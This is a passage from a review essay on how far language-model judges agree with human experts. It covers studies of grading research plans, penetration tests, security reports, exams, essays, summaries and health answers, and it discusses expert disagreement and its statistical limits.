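| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.47 | 4.41 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.72 | 4.24 | 100% | 67% |

The human and model reviewers gave the human plans similar scores, but the two strongest models scored the model-written plans almost a point higher than the human reviewers did. The models didn't favour their own developer's products. Both Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave their highest average scores to the plans by ChatGPT.

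The models' preference for model-written plans more likely comes from features of the plans than from recognising that a model wrote them. Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro identified every author correctly, so they could have favoured plans by models. But when Liu and colleagues had a version of ChatGPT score all the plans before it considered who wrote them, the gap in scores stayed the same. Sonnet 4.6 mistook a third of the model-written plans for human ones and still scored model-written plans higher on average.

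The scores for each criterion suggest that presentation influenced the models' judgments. The two strongest models scored the model-written plans 1.1 to 1.2 points above the human ones on clarity and on listing resources. The difference was 0.6 to 0.8 points on methods and feasibility, which take more knowledge of physics to judge. This resembles the case of the tidy page of bad password advice, except that here nobody knows which plans would work.

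"Bias" is a slightly strong word for this result, because the human reviewers often disagreed with one another and weren't specialists in every topic, so the models could be right about some plans. There were also only eight human plans, which varied in effort, and the human reviewers gave one of them just 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the model plans' advantage over it, which they take to mean that the models' advantage comes from projects with weak human plans. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the advantage is the model plans' score minus the human plan's score, so an unfairly low mark for the human plan increases it.

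The human and model reviewers reacted very differently to the same features. The human reviewers described many of the model-written plans as "too clean" or noticed that they followed a template, and used this to guess the author. But they rated those plans only slightly higher for clarity, with an average of 3.77 compared with 3.69 for the human plans. Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also identified the template as a sign of a model author, and gave the plans that followed it nearly full marks for clarity.

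## Marking security work and exams against written criteria

The rubric for research proposals left judges to decide whether an idea was important or an experiment likely to work. Experts can write criteria that leave the judge much less to decide. At the extreme, they supply the right answer and the judge only checks whether the work contains it, so a judge's high score may be due more to the criteria than to the judge's ability. But detailed criteria don't guarantee a high score. In JudgmentBench, both lawyers and models separated good answers from weaker ones less well when they used rubrics than when they compared answers.

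### Turning a security test into yes-or-no questions

In a *penetration test*, people with permission try to break into a computer system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. A good tester reaches the goal without interrupting normal work or touching machines the owner has ruled out. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) examined whether models can check whether an AI agent doing the testing meets these standards.

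Experienced testers helped write the criteria as a tree. The whole test is at the top, with three branches below it: operational objectives (what the agent achieved), operational security (how quietly and carefully it worked) and tradecraft (whether it was thorough and adapted to setbacks). Each branch divides into smaller requirements until it reaches statements that are either true or false, such as that the agent left a particular machine alone. The judge rules on each statement separately. A program then averages the rulings at each level up the tree, using weights the experts chose.

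Thirteen models judged the records of three tests on a practice network. The records averaged 138 actions, too long for some models to read at once, so the judges searched them with software tools. A human tester's rulings served as the correct answers. The table shows F1 scores for six of the judges. Random rulings scored 0.49 overall.

| Judge | Overall | Objectives | Operational security | Tradecraft |
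|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

All three Claude models did well on objectives and badly on operational security. One reason may be that the record usually shows whether the agent gained access to an account, but not whether it worked discreetly. For example, one operational-security criterion is that the agent did not start new processes "when avoidable". To apply it, the judge has to know what else the agent could have done and what each tool does in the background.

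That doesn't explain why the GPT-4.1 models did so much better than the Claude models. Caldwell and colleagues suggest differences in training, but they can only speculate because the companies don't publish the details. Model family can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's o3-mini scored zero on operational security. GPT-4.1 also ran the agent in all three tests, so the two best judges of operational security were marking work by a model from their own family. If the human tester had passed most of that work, a judge biased towards its own family would have scored well even if it couldn't assess security.

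The gap may also be partly noise. Objectives made up most of the criteria, so the operational-security scores are based on fewer statements, and when there are few, one or two mistakes can change F1 sharply. For example, if the agent met only three requirements, a judge that failed to credit two of them and made no other mistake would have an F1 of 0.50.

Some of the judges' errors came from the wording of the criteria. One criterion prohibited guessing passwords by brute force and named a tool that tries them against a live login. Some models failed the agent for *cracking* hashes, which means guessing passwords offline against a stolen file. Security practitioners distinguish the two because only guessing against a live login can lock users out or set off login alarms. Another criterion prohibited repeating scans unnecessarily. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the agent on this criterion for scanning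 too little, which a different criterion covered.

More specific wording fixed both problems. The human testers hadn't needed it, partly because of their background and partly because they had helped write the criteria. Some of the standard had been tacit knowledge, which the models could apply only after someone wrote it down. But Caldwell and colleagues found the ambiguities by studying the judges' mistakes, so the improved criteria need testing on new records.

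### Comparing reports with a known answer

The judge's work is easier when the experts already know what the report should contain. For *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers staged attacks on ten computers and had AI agents investigate and write reports on what had happened and how to repair the damage. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, each specifying a finding and the evidence for it. For each checkpoint, a report could earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two for a correct and complete repair plan.

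Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro judged the reports. To check their judgments, one security expert graded ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' scores. The expert's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' scores and differed from them by 0.15 points on average.

The models achieved these excellent results with the answers in front of them. When the same three models took the test as investigators, without the checkpoints, Opus 4.7 earned 79% of the detection points (on nine of the ten computers, because it refused the tenth), GPT-5.4 Pro earned 73% and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 55%. As judges, however, all three agreed with one another about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.87. Much of the expertise was therefore in the checkpoints, which let Gemini recognise in someone else's report many findings that it would probably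 have missed itself.

There was only one human grader, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed with the first. It is also unknown whether agreement was as high on the more subjective checkpoints, such as whether the investigation was thorough.

The judge had even more help in a study of code auditing. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) compared five methods of finding security flaws in 50 pieces of code. Each method produced a list of possible flaws with explanations. The judge, GPT-5.4, received the public description of the known flaw, the repaired code and the developers' note about the repair. It then decided whether each item on the list explained the known flaw.

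Two doctoral students in security independently checked 50 of these items. They agreed with each other every time and with the judge on 48. The judge had wrongly rejected the other two.

The 96% agreement is less impressive than it looks because most items don't match the known flaw. The five methods listed 912 items in total and explained the known flaw in 122 cases. If one item matched in each of those cases, a random sample of 50 would contain about seven matches, and a judge that rejected everything would agree with the students on 43 items. A judge that found five of the seven and made no other errors would reach 96% agreement and a kappa of about 0.81, which is still good, but it would miss two correct explanations. Liu and Böhme checked every match the actual judge accepted in the whole study and found only one that was false.

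A known answer also includes only the flaws that its writers knew about. Liu and Böhme checked the first item that their own method listed for each of 50 pieces of code. Of these items, 23 matched the known flaw, 13 were false alarms, and 14 were real flaws that the known answer didn't mention. A judge that treated every unmatched item as wrong would have rejected those 14 real flaws.

### Marking two computer-science exams

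Exams require finer distinctions because students can earn partial credit. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students and a machine-learning exam taken by 1,038. Two people had independently marked every submission. The models received the question, the rubric, a reference solution, marking guidelines and the student's code, but couldn't run the code.

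On the computer-vision exam, the two human markers differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. Gemini 3 Flash differed from their average by only 1.64. But a pair's average, like a panel's majority verdict, is easier to match than one person's marks. If the markers' errors are independent, unbiased, normally distributed and equally large, a third human marker would differ from the pair's average by about

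2.61 × √(3/4) = 2.26

so a model needs an error below 2.26 to beat a human marker.

Habibullah and colleagues therefore used a fairer test of whether a model could replace one of the markers. If the human markers gave a student G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>2</sub> points and the model gave A, the student's result is

d = ½(|A − G<sub>1</sub>| + |A − G<sub>2</sub>|) − |G<sub>1</sub> − G<sub>2</sub>|

The average of *d* over all students is zero if the model's marks differ from the two people's marks as much as those two people's marks differ from each other, and negative if the model's marks differ less. *The Alternative Annotator Test* uses a similar idea with larger panels, by leaving out one person at a time and comparing both that person and the model with everyone else.

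For the computer-vision exam, the table shows the results of this test and the effect of an instruction to mark harshly. Habibullah and colleagues don't give an exact value of *d* for either of the last two models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Average error | Average *d* | Average error when told to be harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.64 | −0.54 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | −0.37 | 2.75 |
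| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | +0.19 | 4.43 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | +1.03 | 5.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | +1.13 | 5.17 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | – | 9.66 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | – | 26.03 |

Both larger Gemini models did better than a human marker on this test. GPT-5.5 did about as well as a human marker, since its *d* wasn't significantly different from zero. Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 5 did worse. On the same assumptions as before, a marker who always gave the true mark would have an average *d* of −0.76, so Gemini 3 Flash came fairly close to the best possible result.

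Passing the test doesn't show that a model's marks are right, because people who follow the same rubric can make the same mistakes. The standard for passing also depends on the markers. Some pairs of markers differed by less than one point on average and others by more than three, and a model can replace a careless marker more easily than a careful one.

### What the exam criteria left out

Habibullah and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered. Without the reference solution, Flash-Lite went from marking about 1.8 points too low to about 3.3 too high, apparently because it accepted work it would have recognized as wrong with the solution. Removing the marking guidelines or the breakdown of points changed its average error by at most 0.12. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had been marking much too harshly, improved by about three points without the solution, which had evidently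 made it too rigid.

The harsh instruction was a three-sentence addition that a busy instructor might write. It ended "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly", which contradicted a rubric full of partial credit. It raised the average error of 14 of the 17 downloadable models to eight points or more, and Mistral Small gave almost every student zero. On one answer that both human markers had given full marks, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B listed ten points' worth of correct work in its explanation and then entered a score of zero.

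The stronger commercial models became harsher but kept marking. Flash-Lite gave the students lower marks but still ranked them in much the same order. Its average error rose from 3.34 to 5.75, while the rank correlation between its marks and the human ones fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. On the machine-learning exam, the same instruction made seven of the 17 downloadable models more accurate, because they had been too generous before. Setting the right level of strictness is therefore a separate problem from recognising better work.

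The models learned things from examples of human marking that weren't in the written criteria. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams. For students whose work wasn't in the training data, the models' average error fell from 5.54 points to 1.87 on the computer-vision exam, and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the machine-learning exam, which was out of about 65. After fine-tuning, all five were at least as good as a human marker on the replacement test, and the harsh instruction barely affected them.

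The models partly learned how strict to be on these particular exams. But training on either exam alone also reduced the average error on the other, from 5.54 to 3.57 in one case and from 7.95 to 5.36 in the second. The models had apparently also learned some marking habits that the two courses shared.

### Partial credit on a Linux exam

Students can often solve a Linux problem with several different commands, and a single wrong character can make any of them wrong. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, collected 1,200 short answers from an operating-systems exam. Three instructors marked them with a rubric they had refined over several years. It listed acceptable solutions, common errors and the deduction for each error.

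The study measures agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers. It is 1 when markers agree perfectly. The three instructors reached 0.949, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.888 with the rubric and 0.829 without it. The study used a different version of the measure for each group, so consistent harshness or generosity lowers the instructors' figure but not the models'.

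Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues also sorted the questions into four levels and concluded that agreement falls as questions become more complex, but their figures don't show a steady decline. The table shows these figures averaged over the four models.

| Level | Example commands | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reading information | ls, cat | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 2: basic changes | mkdir, cp | 0.75 | 0.85 |
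| 3: permissions and combined commands | chmod, find | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 4: advanced management | kill, scp | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With the rubric, agreement was almost the same at levels 2, 3 and 4. Without it, agreement at level 4 was as high as at level 1. This isn't very surprising, because the level depends on how hard a command is to understand or how much it can change the system, whichever is higher. Stopping a program with "kill" can have serious effects, but an answer that uses it may be short and easy to mark. These results therefore give little support to the study's advice that models can mark the lower levels while people should mark the higher ones.

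The rubric raised agreement most at level 2, by 0.10, and least at level 4, by 0.02. The name "no rubric" is misleading, because the published prompt for that condition includes the correct answer. The experiment therefore measures how much agreement improves when the models get the alternative solutions and the list of deductions as well as a reference answer. The models might have done considerably worse without any answer.

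Even the full rubric didn't cover everything the instructors knew. Some students gave a file an unexpected name in one question and then used that name correctly in the next. The models marked each question separately and deducted points because the name didn't match the reference answer. Giving the models the whole exam, or adding a line to the rubric about names carried over from earlier questions, might fix many of these errors. The instructors didn't need such a line because they could see what the students were trying to do.

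### Right and wrong reference answers in physics

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human markers on problems, graphs and essays. The table shows how closely the models' rankings of the work matched the human markers' rankings. Except for the graphs, the figures use the average mark from five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1.

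| Work | What the models received | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| University exam problems | No solution | 0.70 |
| School and textbook problems | No solution | 0.85 |
| School and textbook problems | Correct solution | 0.89 |
| School and textbook problems | False solution | 0.77 |
| Graphs | General 0–5 scale | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Essays | No guidance | 0.09 |
| Essays | Course guidance | −0.04 |
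| Essays | Course guidance and marked examples | 0.03 |

The models ranked the problems fairly well even without a solution, so they must have supplied some of the physics themselves. But all five gave full marks to a plausible wrong answer to a problem that asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer counted only the weight of the water and left out the air above it, which made the result almost seven times too small.

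When the models had the correct solution, such unanimous mistakes became rare. The number of wrong answers that every model gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that every model gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Some of these mistakes were needlessly literal. For example, the models rejected 9.361 when the official answer was 9.4 yards.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models false solutions, made by changes such as flipping a sign or multiplying a number by ten. The average error was 32% of the available marks with a false solution and 13% with no solution. The models often marked according to the false solution even when the student's working was correct. So although written criteria can make up for expertise a model lacks, wrong criteria can lead it to misjudge work it could have marked correctly without them.

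GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the problems, so real students' work may be harder to mark. The graphs came from both students and models. Human markers gave the students' sets an average of 64.3 points out of 70 and the models' sets 40.7, a gap that probably made the sets easier to rank than the work of an ordinary class.

### Essay marks that look right

The essays show that a model's marks can resemble human marks without separating strong work from weak. Yeadon and colleagues used 55 submissions, each containing five short essays on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Five people marked them out of 100. The models marked the essays under three conditions, one of which included five marked submissions chosen to range from weak to strong.

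| Markers | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 (between two people) |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Models, course guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| Models, guidance and marked examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The marked examples cut the models' error from 12.9 to 3.2, less than half the typical difference between two people's marks. But the rank correlation stayed near zero, so the models had learned which marks are typical but still couldn't tell which essays deserved higher ones.

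A marker who gave every essay 66 without reading it could do as well as the models. If the five people's errors are independent and roughly normal, the average of their marks for an essay has a standard deviation of only about 2.9 across essays. Giving every essay 66 would then produce an average error of about 2.3, lower than the models' 3.2.

It would be unfair to blame only the models for the poor ranking, because the human markers hardly agreed either. The rank correlation between two of them averaged 0.054, and their intraclass correlation was 0.035, compared with 0.949 for the Linux instructors. With *r* as the intraclass correlation of single marks, the reliability of the average of five people's marks is

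5r / (1 + 4r) = 0.154

Even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about √0.154, or 0.39. Another human marker of the same quality would reach about √(0.035 × 0.154), or 0.07. The models' correlations, from −0.04 to 0.09, are indistinguishable from that marker's, especially with only 55 submissions. So the models failed to rank the essays as the human average did, but a typical person would probably have failed too.

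The human markers had the same course guidance as the models, which listed material from the course and ideas an essay might include. Evidently this wasn't enough to give even the human markers a common standard. The Linux rubric, by contrast, specified how many points to deduct for each common error. Such a list is easier to write for commands than for essays on quantum mechanics, where a good argument can take many forms.

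Some of the essays were written by AI models. Human markers gave these almost the same average mark as the students' essays (66.4 and 66.2), but model markers usually gave them lower marks. With no guidance, the model markers' average error was 5.4 marks higher on the AI-written essays. With the physics research plans, by contrast, models favoured model-written work. The model markers may have been unfair to the AI-written essays, or they may have noticed weaknesses that the human markers missed. These marks are too unreliable to show which. Either way, a model that passes a replacement test on students' work still needs a separate test on AI-written work before it replaces a human marker.

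## How far experts agree with models, with lay raters and with each other

The physics essays made a poor test because the human markers barely agreed on them. Even when a panel agrees well, it may be the wrong standard, because another panel may agree equally well on different judgments. A judge's "agreement with humans" therefore means little unless we know which humans it was compared with.

### One judge, two panels

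SummEval contains 1,600 summaries by 16 programs that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts (people with a background in summarisation research) and five crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares their ratings with those the open-weight model Qwen2.5 gave the same summaries. Averaged over the four criteria, the model's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

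One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. A weak judge model doesn't explain the gap either. The judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to 0.55 for one 64 times larger, but its correlation with the crowd never got above about 0.05. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings just as badly.

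To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan measured how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between programs, and how much from differences between articles. If x̄ is the overall average, and group *g* (one program or one article) has n<sub>g</sub> summaries with an average rating of x̄<sub>g</sub>, the share is

η² = Σ n<sub>g</sub>(x̄<sub>g</sub> − x̄)² / Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)²

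where the bottom sum runs over all the summaries. The table gives the range over the four criteria. Random ratings would also produce small shares, because group averages differ by luck.

| Ratings by | Share from programs | Share from articles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (largest version) | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowdworkers | about 1% | 11–16% |
| Random ratings | about 1% | about 6% |

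The experts and the model both rated some programs consistently above others. The crowdworkers rated all 16 about the same, even though their ratings pass the usual reliability checks.

Narayanan concludes that the crowd's ratings vary mainly by article, but the article accounts for only 11–16% of the variation. About 83% of the variation in the crowd's average ratings was consistent between workers, so they agreed mostly about differences between individual summaries that, oddly, neither the article nor the program explains. One possible explanation is that the published data attaches the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles. This would preserve the workers' agreement but remove any link between their ratings and the programs or the experts. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but its checks on the data wouldn't detect it.

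Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second. After the first round, they agreed with one another slightly less than the crowdworkers did, so expertise alone can't explain the gap between the panels.

Agreement between a judge and the experts also depends on how it is measured. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested two newer models on SummEval using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on three criteria, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when a judge is stricter than the experts. Under the fluency rubric, the models had to look for capitalisation errors, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case, so the models may have marked them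 all down for something the experts ignored. Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts on fluency, which fits this explanation.

### Specialists and lay users choosing between answers

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-cited comparison of specialists with a model judge. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each read 25 questions from their field, with one answer by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 and ten lay users per field compared the same pairs of answers.

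| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

The model's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that Szymanski and colleagues compared it with one overall choice per group on each of the 25 questions. If so, telling the model to act as an expert changed its agreement by one question in each field, and it agreed with lay users on only four or five more questions than with specialists. But comparing these figures with the specialists' agreement with each other would then overrate the model, because an eleventh specialist might have matched the group's choice up to 85% of the time.

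In their explanations, the specialists objected to answers that could do harm, and the model often missed these problems. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. The specialists also cared about exact wording. A dietitian preferred an answer partly because it used "milk" where the other used "dairy". Both the specialists and the model cited clarity, but the model tended to use the word for more detail, while the specialists used it for something a client could take in. A psychologist pointed out that a long answer might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

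Later results are mixed. In *Savaal* (2025), GPT-4o rated 420 exam questions that experts had also reviewed. It rarely gave a negative rating, and optimising the prompt automatically didn't bring its ratings closer to theirs. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) reports that model judges matched the majority of three experts on about 78% of 200 comparisons. Those experts compared a model's reply with a real one from an online community, which may be easier than comparing two models' answers.

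### Agreement that lay raters don't reach

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support, where a pleasant reply isn't always a good one. GPT-5.6, sometimes instructed to act as a friend or a therapist, replied to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. The raters looked for three behaviours in the replies: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's own account of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsing is the risky one, because a reply that sounds warm and reasonable can strengthen a mistaken belief.

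Two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme rated 60 replies. Two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed well with the annotators' average, with weighted kappas (which penalise large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.63 to 0.72. Lay raters hardly agreed with one another, with intraclass correlations of 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing. By majority vote, they identified only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both annotators had marked.

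The lay raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the friend endorsed more and reframed less. They may well have been right about how helpful the replies felt, but a judge model trained on their ratings would not learn to prefer the therapist's replies.

Averaging lay ratings considerably improves their agreement with the annotators. For endorsement, the kappa between the lay average and the annotators' average was 0.41, almost the same as the 0.40 between the two annotators. So the lay ratings contained some of the information the annotators used, even though single ratings were very noisy.

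### Analyses that tell experts what they already know

In emotional support, the models were closer to the trained annotators than to the lay raters, but models disagreed with experts about analyses of specialised documents. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compares two ways of having a model analyse collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One uses a single prompt, and the other takes the model through a series of steps, such as identifying hidden assumptions and looking for what is missing.

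Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all scored the step-by-step analyses higher than the single-prompt ones, by 8% to 32%. When judges from two model families picked the better analysis without any criteria, they chose the step-by-step version 96.2% of the time. Of four experts who didn't know which version was which, two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the step-by-step version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no real difference.

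Four experts are too few to show which version experts in general would prefer, especially across three fields. But if experts shared the models' preference, at least three of the four would almost certainly have chosen the step-by-step version. The models praised the step-by-step analyses mostly for stating assumptions, while the experts who disliked them said these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. A newcomer to hand surgery might find the same list very useful, so a plausible explanation is that the models were judging the analyses for less expert readers.

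Model judges also have strong preferences in fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), they preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for human raters. All five judging set-ups shared this preference, but three used the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How disagreement limits a judge's score

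If experts disagree, even a perfect judge can't match them all, as with the physics essays. The same calculation works for the emotional-support study if we treat weighted kappa as a correlation. If *r* is the correlation between the two annotators, the reliability of their average is R = 2r / (1 + r). A perfect judge would correlate at √R with that average, and another equally reliable annotator would correlate at √(rR).

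| Behaviour | Between the two annotators | Model judges with their average | Predicted for another annotator | Predicted for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Although the judges' scores are similar for all three behaviours, the models probably did worse than another annotator would on soothing and may have done better on endorsement. Chi and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the models beat the annotators on endorsement. The 0.40 comes from only 60 replies and could plausibly be as high as 0.64. If it were, another annotator would score about 0.71, higher than both models.

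Experts may not even agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. When experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. If an expert's two scores are independent draws from the same distribution, a judge that always picked the expert's most likely score would be exactly right between 37.5% and 61% of the time. (The upper limit is the square root of 0.375.) The sample may be tiny, because the published percentages are consistent with as few as eight scores.

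Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, imitate each expert. For seven of the nine experts, editing the model with both the expert's background and stated criteria worked less well than using the background alone. This may be because the criteria left out tacit knowledge, or because the experts wrote them after scoring and were partly rationalising. The model did worst on innovativeness, where it matched the expert's exact score only 4% of the time. Random guessing would do better on any scale with fewer than 25 steps, so the model was probably using the wrong part of the scale, and the result is only weak evidence that innovativeness is especially hard to judge.

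Labellers disagree more on some texts than on others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models and three doctoral students labelled texts from 14 political-science studies, for example by whether a passage concerned fiscal policy. Five specialists then labelled texts from two of the studies. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were the texts on which they disagreed most.

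| Agreement | Texts on which models agree | Texts that divide models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 93% | 60% |
| Models with specialists | 90% | 56% |
| Crowdworkers with specialists | 68% | 66% |
| Crowdworkers with each other | 60% | 66% |

There were two possible labels, so 60% isn't far from what guessing could produce. On the divisive texts, a model that agreed with a specialist 56% of the time did nearly as well as another specialist. A judge's overall score therefore depends heavily on how many divisive texts a test contains. Each group had only 20 texts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall of 33 points is large. The crowdworkers' agreement didn't fall like this, mostly because it was already so low on the easy texts.

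### When disagreement is a difference of view

Some disagreement is error, or at least avoidable. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three students rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. The students had written the new instructions and already labelled the same texts, so agreement might have risen less among other people. But several recent models also agreed more closely with the students afterwards. Discussion can also help, as it did when the AI safety researchers in TASTE found that they had misread a proposal.

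Other disagreements persist despite clear instructions and discussion. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with a detailed rubric for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies on eight scales. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide than on replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, although a shared standard presumably matters more for suicide.

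Agreement was lowest on whether replies made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist wanted each reply to say explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of them a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The average for those 163 replies is 3, and a judge that learned to predict it would reproduce an opinion that neither psychiatrist held.

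A line in the rubric could have settled how to score this scale, but only by choosing one psychiatrist's view over the other's. In the interviews, each psychiatrist could explain the standard behind their ratings, and the ratings followed it consistently. This suggests a difference of view rather than carelessness, because careless errors would be scattered in both directions, and the person who made them would usually accept a correction.

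Salinas and colleagues (2026) point out that in law, history and philosophy, two opposing answers can both be excellent. Interviews reported in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) suggest that specialists from different backgrounds work through broadly similar steps and disagree mainly on difficult cases. In *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), two cybersecurity experts rated 71 short explanations, and their reasons varied even where their ratings were the same.

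It can also be unclear whether models should match the experts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. The experiments varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, though sympathy shouldn't matter legally. When the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. The students upheld it 91% of the time and the judges 40%.

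GPT-4o would look like a novice if the judges' decisions were treated as the correct answers, but it did better than the judges at following the law. The precedent wasn't binding, though, and experienced judges may have good reasons to depart from precedent. The judges' 40% is also very uncertain, because there were only about eight judges for each version of the case. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), draws on another experiment, in which judges again paid little attention to the law, but sympathy for one side didn't sway them either.

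## Why the distinction is hard for language models

Disagreement among experts accounts for some of the models' low scores, but models also misjudge work that experts agree on. There are at least four possible reasons for this. A model may lack the knowledge to check the work. It may have the knowledge but respond to surface cues instead. The experts' standard may be tacit, so the model has little to learn it from. Or the model may internally represent the difference between good and bad work but give a score that doesn't reflect it.

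A judge can have more than one of these problems, but they have different remedies. For instance, a reference answer should help a judge that lacks knowledge, but it won't do much for one that ranks work correctly and scores all of it too harshly.

### Missing knowledge

If a model has learned that passwords should be stored encrypted, it will probably prefer the beginner's password answer to the expert's, however carefully it compares them.

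People have the same problem when they choose between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to believe. *The emergent basis of expert trust* lists some of Goldman's suggestions: look at the experts' track records, find out what most of their field thinks, or see whose arguments are stronger. But Goldman concedes that laypeople don't always have the background information they need to do these things. To check a track record, for example, you have to know which of the expert's past claims were right.

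An LLM judge usually has even less evidence, because the two answers come without names, track records or other experts' opinions. It has to assess the arguments alone, which is hard for a non-expert.

One reply to Goldman is that people can learn whom to trust. *The emergent basis of expert trust* models this as reinforcement learning, in which members of a community adjust their trust according to results. An LLM judge rarely receives feedback on whether its verdicts were right, so it can't learn this way unless someone builds that feedback in.

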